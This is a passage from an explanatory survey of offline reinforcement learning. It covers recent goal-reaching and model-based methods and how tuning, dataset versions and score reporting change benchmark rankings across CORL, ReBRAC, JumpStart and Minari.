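In September 2026, Jeon and Lee raised the best average on five of the hardest goal-reaching tasks from 55% to 64%. Their method, DCRL, repeatedly cuts a logged trajectory in half until only single steps remain. It learns values for the short pieces first and then combines those values. If a state's value is γ raised to the number of steps to the goal, the value of a 50-step route is the product of the values of its two 25-step halves. With 50-step targets, a 3,000-step route needs a chain of 6 estimates instead of 59.

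These products describe only routes that someone actually took, so DCRL also uses multi-step targets to join different trajectories.

| Task | IQL | Multi-step learning | Transitive RL | SHARSA | DCRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giant humanoid maze | 3 | 78 | 79 | 42 | 93 |
| 20 buttons | 20 | 92 | 97 | 90 | 100 |
| 24 buttons | 17 | 53 | 51 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 41 | 21 | 0 | 74 | 37 |
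| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 16 | 49 | 45 | 55 | 64 |

When Jeon and Lee trained DCRL on long segments before short ones, its success in the humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%. DCRL's lead over SHARSA is less certain, because several of the older methods' scores match those the 2025 study recorded after 1 million updates, and SHARSA reached 71% on the 24-button puzzle after 5 million. DCRL assumes that actions have predictable outcomes, since the product rule generally fails otherwise.

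SHARSA remains well ahead on the cube tasks. These tasks take far fewer steps than the humanoid maze, so length alone does not explain why they are hard. On CALVIN, a separate robot-arm benchmark, DCRL completed a sequence of four subtasks in only 8% of attempts, and the best hierarchical method did so in 3%.

The reward-based versions of the long mazes are also far from solved. In September 2026, *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduced ALBUM, a method that averages about 90% over five goals in the large AntMaze, compared with 53% for IQL. In the giant maze it averages 28%, compared with 26% for ReBRAC, a successor to TD3+BC. In the large humanoid maze it reaches under 2%. The best method in the comparison reaches about 11% there, using IQL's critic to select among a flow policy's actions.

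### Long imagined trajectories without pessimism

A learned model of the environment can also lengthen the target. The program can use it to simulate its own policy for many steps, so the rewards don't depend on the behaviour policy's mistakes. MOPO and COMBO kept the simulated trajectories short and added pessimism, because model errors also accumulate. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) instead uses long simulated trajectories and no explicit pessimism.

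NEUBAY trains an ensemble of models and treats each as a possible version of the real environment. It draws one model for each imagined trajectory and trains the policy to do well on average across them, with no penalty for uncertainty. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to try an uncertain action and adjust its later actions based on the result.

Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines over 100 plays. The log covers only one machine, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always chooses that machine. The agent trained on the average briefly tries the other and keeps playing it if it pays better. This agent loses a little when the unknown machine is worse and gains much more when that machine is clearly better.

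Without a penalty, overestimated values become a serious risk. Long imagined trajectories reduce this risk because the critic's estimate after H imagined steps has a weight of only γᴴ in the target. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. NEUBAY commonly imagines 64 to 512 steps, and stops when the models disagree too much. Versions limited to short trajectories failed because of severe overestimation.

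NEUBAY performed about as well overall as the leading conservative methods across 33 datasets from D4RL and NeoRL, another offline benchmark, and set new best scores on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality logs and with medium-quality logs of moderate coverage. Conservative methods did better on many of the others. That fits the slot-machine example, since trying something new helps less when the log already contains good behaviour.

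These results show that penalizing unfamiliar actions is not necessary for good average performance. A method still has to control overestimation, and NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to determine when to stop relying on its models. It also gives up the worst-case protection that motivates pessimism. Testing an unknown action is reasonable with a slot machine but too risky with a patient. Testing would not help in the three-action example either, because the attempt ends after one choice.

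### Values or policies

With the large OGBench logs, changing the critic's target helped on the puzzles, but more data and flow policies did not. These results qualify the earlier bottleneck study's conclusion that value learning was often no longer the main limit.

Policies still limit performance on other tasks. Hierarchical cloning made progress on the task with eight cubes, where every non-hierarchical method in the 2025 study failed. Bagatella and colleagues provide further evidence from a method that leaves the critic unchanged and adjusts the policy during the test. At regular intervals, the method finds logged segments that start near the current state, uses the critic to keep those most likely to lead to the goal, and trains the policy briefly on them. This substantially improved several standard methods on goal-reaching tasks, and larger networks using the same amount of computation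 at test time did not match it. The original policies had evidently not used information that was already in the log and the critic.

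## 2021–2026: how tuning and dataset choice change the rankings

Researchers usually compare offline methods using their own code, settings and choice of datasets. These choices can matter more than the algorithm. CQL's total on the six AntMaze datasets was 303.6 in the original D4RL evaluation. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports only 89.0, despite following CQL's official code and searching its settings carefully.

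### Why published scores are hard to compare

The mismatch in dataset versions that made one-step learning look better can greatly distort a comparison. On version 0 of hopper-medium-replay, CQL scored 48.6 and cloning scored 11.8. In *CORL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) reran both on version 2 and got 95.1 and 29.8, though different code may explain some of the rise.

Papers also copy old scores from one another. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) ran most of the methods in their AntMaze comparison themselves but took CQL's scores from a 2022 paper. Those scores match the 2020 ones to the decimal.

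Three or four random seeds are often too few. In the same 2023 tests, TD3+BC averaged 55.1 on hopper-medium-replay with a standard deviation of 31.7 across ten seeds. With that spread, an average of three seeds has a standard error of about 18 points.

The choice of which evaluations to report can also change the rankings. In the 2023 rerun that failed to reproduce CQL's AntMaze scores, TD3+BC totalled 597.7 on nine locomotion datasets when the experimenters averaged its last few evaluations, and 737.8 when they took its best evaluation during training. IQL totalled 690.2 from its last few evaluations, so TD3+BC looks much worse than IQL when judged by its own last few evaluations and somewhat better when judged by its best.

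Picking the best checkpoint requires running policies in the simulator, as does most hyperparameter tuning. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) points out that many papers do this extensively without reporting how many policies they tried, so the scores partly reflect how much tuning each team did.

### What reimplementation found

CORL is a library that implements each algorithm in a single file. Tarasov and colleagues used it to run ten methods on 30 D4RL datasets with four seeds each, keeping to the published settings where they could. The table shows average final scores for seven of the methods. The first two columns each cover HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

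| Method | medium-replay | medium-expert | AntMaze | Adroit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 29.1 | 69.1 | 17.2 | 48.2 |
| Cloning, top 10% | 49.5 | 103.3 | 19.7 | 42.7 |
| TD3+BC | 65.0 | 100.7 | 19.3 | 10.4 |
| CQL | 71.1 | 101.5 | 50.7 | 1.5 |
| IQL | 74.7 | 104.6 | 57.2 | 53.4 |
| ReBRAC | 76.8 | 108.4 | 78.4 | 59.4 |
| EDAC | 82.9 | 108.2 | 0.0 | 18.8 |

The methods now score about the same on the medium-expert logs, which none of them handled reliably in 2020. Even filtered cloning, which copies only the best tenth of the trajectories, does well there. On medium-replay, however, every value-based method in the table beats filtered cloning by at least 15 points, which fits the pattern in IQL's original results.

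No method is best on every task. EDAC has the best medium-replay average but never reaches the goal in AntMaze. CQL's score of 1.5 on Adroit probably reflects unsuitable settings more than a flaw in conservatism. Tarasov and colleagues found CQL extremely sensitive to its settings, and some that worked in one programming framework failed in another. On AntMaze it needed critics with five hidden layers, but these made it worse on other tasks. Over all 30 datasets, 12 of which are from Adroit, plain cloning averaged 38.0 and CQL 37.6, even though CQL led by 78.3 to 50.4 on locomotion.

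The rerun in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* tested 20 implementation choices. Five of them each lowered IQL's locomotion total by 14% to 17%. Three were discussed earlier: a higher τ, training the policy after the value networks, and leaving out reward normalization. The other two were a lower policy learning rate (14.4%) and a policy whose spread does not depend on the state (14.6%), though the paper elsewhere calls that last effect negligible for IQL. A 14% loss is about 100 points, while the published totals of IQL, CQL and the one-step method differ by only 14 points.

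The same choices also do not suit every algorithm. Reward normalization helped IQL but lowered CQL's total by 8.7%. Critic regularized regression, another form of advantage-weighted cloning, rose from 525.2 to 702.3 after a search over these choices, passing IQL's 692.4.

The kind of log mattered as much. On six control tasks from RL Unplugged, whose logs sample an agent's whole training history, plain SAC totalled 3,090 and an improved CQL totalled 2,077. On D4RL locomotion, the same SAC implementation scored 91 and the same CQL implementation scored 718. The broad coverage of the RL Unplugged logs probably explains SAC's lead there, as with the Atari logs of 2019. Results varied a lot between individual tasks, though. On the running task, TD3+BC scored 754 and SAC scored 240.

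### ReBRAC: old algorithm, new details

ReBRAC adds several changes from earlier papers to TD3+BC. It uses three hidden layers instead of two, larger training batches on locomotion, and separate penalties for the actor and the critic. It also applies layer normalization to the critic, which rescales the signals between layers and seems to keep value estimates from growing uncontrollably on unfamiliar actions. For AntMaze, it raises the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, so a reward 400 steps away keeps 67% of its weight instead of 2%.

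Tarasov and colleagues tuned on four seeds and tested on new ones, which guards against picking settings that did well by chance. They also tuned TD3+BC, so ReBRAC's gains do not come from tuning alone.

| Version | Locomotion | AntMaze | Adroit | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3+BC, tuned | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| ReBRAC without layer normalization | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |
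| ReBRAC without the critic penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| ReBRAC without the actor penalty | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |

The actor penalty is still essential, but the critic penalty hardly matters. The effect of each design change also depends on the others. Without the higher discount factor, ReBRAC's AntMaze score falls from 75.3 to 21.0, yet raising the discount factor alone did not help TD3+BC.

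This makes many earlier comparisons doubtful. A new algorithm that uses deep, normalized networks can easily beat the original TD3+BC, but the improvement may come from the networks.

### Counting the policies tried

Tarasov and colleagues estimated how well each method would do if a user with no simulator had to deploy one untested policy, and how much it would gain if the user could test several policies with different settings and keep the best.

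| Tasks | Method | 1 policy | 3 policies | 10 policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locomotion | IQL | 65.0 | 71.7 | 73.6 |
| Locomotion | ReBRAC | 62.0 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| AntMaze | IQL | 29.8 | 43.1 | 53.2 |
| AntMaze | ReBRAC | 67.9 | 76.1 | 79.9 |
| Adroit | IQL | 53.1 | 53.7 | 54.1 |
| Adroit | ReBRAC | 44.1 | 56.1 | 58.6 |

IQL is better than ReBRAC on locomotion and Adroit with one policy, but ReBRAC leads everywhere with three. The one-policy figures are only a rough guide because they depend on how wide a range of settings the experimenters chose for each method.

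This calculation also assumes that a test reveals a policy's true average return, but one attempt gives only one noisy return. Jackson and colleagues therefore count individual attempts. They define a method as an algorithm plus a range for each setting, and the ranges are the same on every dataset. They train 20 policies with settings drawn from these ranges and take eight at a time. A bandit algorithm chooses which of the eight to try next, favouring policies that have done well or that it has rarely tried. After each attempt, they record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.

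ReBRAC was the best of ten methods for at least one number of attempts on five of nine datasets, and IQL was the best on four. Outside locomotion, the methods that learn a model of the environment, including MOPO and COMBO, never ranked above sixth and failed to beat cloning. They had originally been tested only on locomotion.

More testing did not always improve the expected score. On hopper-medium, some ReBRAC policies had mediocre averages but occasionally scored higher than the reliable policies ever did. After one attempt with each policy, such a "distractor" could look best, so the expected score dipped before it rose again.

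Jackson and colleagues also used Unifloral, their framework for mixing parts of earlier methods, to combine ReBRAC with IQL's advantage weighting. The combined method, TD3-AWR, beat ReBRAC at every number of attempts on six of the nine datasets, and beat IQL on seven. But the researchers chose ReBRAC and IQL based on results from these same nine datasets, so TD3-AWR still needs to be tested on others.

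### JumpStart: 162,864 policies

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, September 2026) reports by far the largest comparison yet. The team trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. Half of the datasets involve continuous control and half are Atari games. Five of the algorithms ran only on the continuous tasks. For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, the team tried about 200 settings, and they tested each final policy on 100 attempts.

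In 92% of 731 algorithm–dataset pairs, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random seeds with the same settings (83% after removing outliers). Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Running more seeds with a badly chosen configuration therefore gives a more precise estimate of that configuration's score but doesn't show how well the algorithm performs when tuned.

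Tuning also changed how the methods ranked. BCQ did better than IQL on 49 shared datasets with the published settings, but IQL did better after tuning. On continuous tasks, 25 to 50 tuning trials produced most of the improvement in scores, but the rankings took more trials to stabilize.

Omi and colleagues summarise scores with the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters before averaging, and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below a score of 1. They drew thousands of random subsets of the continuous datasets and checked whether the overall winner still came first on both measures.

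| Datasets in the subset | Share with a different winner |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

At 25 datasets the share was about 10%. The usual D4RL locomotion average covers nine datasets from three similar robots, so it is smaller and less varied than any of these subsets. Omi and colleagues also searched the random subsets and found sets of 10 to 12 datasets on which BCQ or Decision Transformer clearly ranked first.

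Rankings also carried over poorly between logs from different sources, such as people, scripts and trained agents. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. It averaged about 0.17 between sources, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes.

Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions and ignores rewards, ranked first overall on continuous control. IQL had the highest interquartile mean on the MuJoCo tasks (locomotion, balancing and simple arms). CQL came last in continuous control but third on Atari, where filtered cloning scored 0.99, plain cloning 0.95 and CQL 0.91. Each of these scores has an uncertainty of about 0.1, so the order of the three methods is uncertain.

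CQL's last place is also somewhat uncertain. Omi and colleagues ran its original code on many of the same datasets and got similar results, so a simple bug is unlikely. But their search did not vary the depth of CQL's networks, and CORL's version needed unusually deep critics for AntMaze.

### What JumpStart says about mixed logs

For mixed-quality logs, these results are much weaker evidence that imitation has overtaken offline reinforcement learning than would be expected from the number of policies.

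The main reason is the scale. JumpStart's normalized score is

(return − random return) / (log's average return − random return)

so a score of 1 means matching the log's average. In the earlier medium-expert example, the logged attempts average 68 and a random policy gets 0, so a clone that gets 68 scores 1. A policy that matches the better half, at 100, scores 1.47, but its optimality gap is 0, exactly like the clone's. The gap gives no credit for improving on the log, which is the whole purpose of offline reinforcement learning.

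The optimality gap and the interquartile mean can hide a large advantage for value learning, as one of the balancing tasks shows. The medium log for the inverted pendulum comes from a policy that keeps a pole upright for only about 100 steps. BCQ, IQL and ReBRAC all scored 11.13 on it, while ACT scored 1.50 and filtered cloning 1.69. The 11.13 scores add nothing to the optimality gap, and the interquartile mean discards them because they are among the highest.

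The logs also favour imitation. Every Atari log comes from a single expert policy. Each MuJoCo log comes from one policy at one stage of training, so even the "simple" and "medium" logs are consistently mediocre rather than mixed. On MuJoCo, seven of the ten methods had interquartile means between 1.017 and 1.035, roughly what imitation should achieve. The maze logs come from planners that steer competently, though often towards other goals.

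That leaves six datasets of clearly mixed behaviour out of 114: the four "cloned" robot-hand logs and two of the kitchen logs. On the cloned ball-moving log, filtered cloning, BCQ, IQL and ACT all scored below 0.01. These are the scores on the other five:

| Dataset | Filtered cloning | BCQ | CQL | IQL | ACT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| door-cloned | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
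| hammer-cloned | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| pen-cloned | 1.70 | 1.53 | 0.39 | 1.34 | 1.40 |
| kitchen-partial | 2.26 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 2.44 | 2.95 |
| kitchen-mixed | 1.97 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.94 | 2.52 |
| Average | 1.40 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 1.18 | 1.40 |

ACT leads on the kitchen tasks, but filtered cloning beats it on all three robot-hand logs and the two tie on average, so ACT's advantage disappears. IQL is not far behind. Decision Transformer, which also uses the logged returns, scored 1.23 on door-cloned, well above everything in the table. So information about rewards seems to help on the hand tasks, even when the method uses it only to select or label trajectories.

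The kitchen scores are harder to interpret because a score well above 1 does not prove that a method has picked out the good behaviour. Plain cloning scored 2.58 on kitchen-partial, although it ignores rewards and so cannot prefer the better demonstrations. Perhaps test attempts last longer than logged ones, or the policy settles on the most common subtasks.

Five datasets from two task families are too few to settle the question. None of them resembles D4RL's medium-replay logs, where CORL's value-based methods clearly outperformed filtered cloning. For logs of that kind, I would give more weight to the CORL comparison, even though it used four seeds and less tuning.

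### Minari's regenerated datasets

D4RL depends on simulator versions that nobody maintains anymore. In November 2026, *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026) published new versions of D4RL's maze, robot-hand and kitchen datasets, with the scripts and random seeds needed to regenerate them. JumpStart had used earlier releases from the same collection.

Younis and colleagues ran six methods with CORL's code and settings unchanged, using three seeds and reporting each run's best checkpoint. CORL also reported best checkpoints, so the two sets of AntMaze averages are about as comparable as old and new scores can be. AWAC is an older actor-critic method that trains its policy by advantage-weighted cloning.

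| Method | Original AntMaze data | Regenerated AntMaze data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 24.0 | 47.0 |
| Cloning, top 10% | 30.6 | 44.0 |
| TD3+BC | 30.1 | 55.5 |
| AWAC | 31.4 | 72.8 |
| CQL | 61.8 | 31.9 |
| IQL | 72.0 | 48.6 |

CQL falls from second place to last, and AWAC rises from third to first. On the large "play" maze, AWAC's score increases from 0.5 to 86.7. The maze software and the planner's journeys both changed, and since even plain cloning improved, the new logs probably contain more journeys worth copying from start to finish. The change in rankings therefore reflects the data more than the methods.

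Other scores are even less comparable. The new ball-in-a-maze task gives the policy its goal as an input and uses different reference returns. Minari's locomotion logs are not regenerated D4RL logs. Their HalfCheetah and Walker2d experts get returns 1.34 and 1.49 times as high as D4RL's, so a score of 100 represents a better policy. The locomotion logs also have no medium-replay or medium-expert versions, so D4RL's most useful mixed logs have no maintained replacement.

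In the Minari paper, Younis and colleagues compare an IQL score of 87.7 in the smallest AntMaze with a score of 87.5 that they wrongly attribute to CORL. CORL's tables give 77.0 for the last checkpoint and 84.0 for the best. The 87.5 matches what Kostrikov and colleagues reported in 2021 for version 0. Younis and colleagues describe their scores as sanity checks and not a leaderboard, which seems right.

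### Choosing settings without a simulator

A hospital or factory that has only a log cannot do any of this tuning. Wu and colleagues found with BRAC that the critic's own values cannot be used to choose settings instead, because a setting that lets the critic overestimate will look excellent.

Fitted Q evaluation is the standard alternative. It holds a trained policy π fixed and trains a new Q-function on the log with the usual Bellman target, in which π chooses the next action. The average of Q(s, π(s)) over starting states estimates the policy's return. Because π no longer changes, it can't learn to exploit the new network's errors as an actor does during training. The estimates also don't have to be accurate, as long as they rank the policies correctly.

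Unlogged actions remain a problem. In the three-action example, fitted Q evaluation would correctly rank a policy that goes right (10) above one that goes left (2). But the log provides no target for going up, so the new network might again output 12 for a policy that does. The method is therefore most trustworthy for comparing policies that stay close to the log. It also has its own settings, such as network size and training length, which the user must choose without a simulator.

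According to Omi and colleagues, Paine and colleagues (2020) trained 2,560 policies with three algorithms on ten continuous-control tasks and found that fitted Q evaluation could often rank the policies well. Jackson and colleagues note that later methods have overtaken those algorithms.

Settings can also come from other datasets. Omi and colleagues pooled the best 10% of trials from each training dataset and used the median of each setting as a new default. On 25 held-out environments, these defaults raised the interquartile mean from 0.47 to 0.70. Full tuning reached 0.93, so the defaults achieved half of the gain without testing any settings on the new task. The other half is hard to get from shared defaults because the settings that matter most differ between datasets.

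Omi and colleagues also trained a model to recommend three algorithms based on features of the log, such as its source, episode length and spread of returns. The best algorithm was among the three for 63% of datasets, compared with 47% when they always recommended the overall leaders. They trained the model on only 57 datasets, few of them mixed, and on scores that measure success against the log's average.
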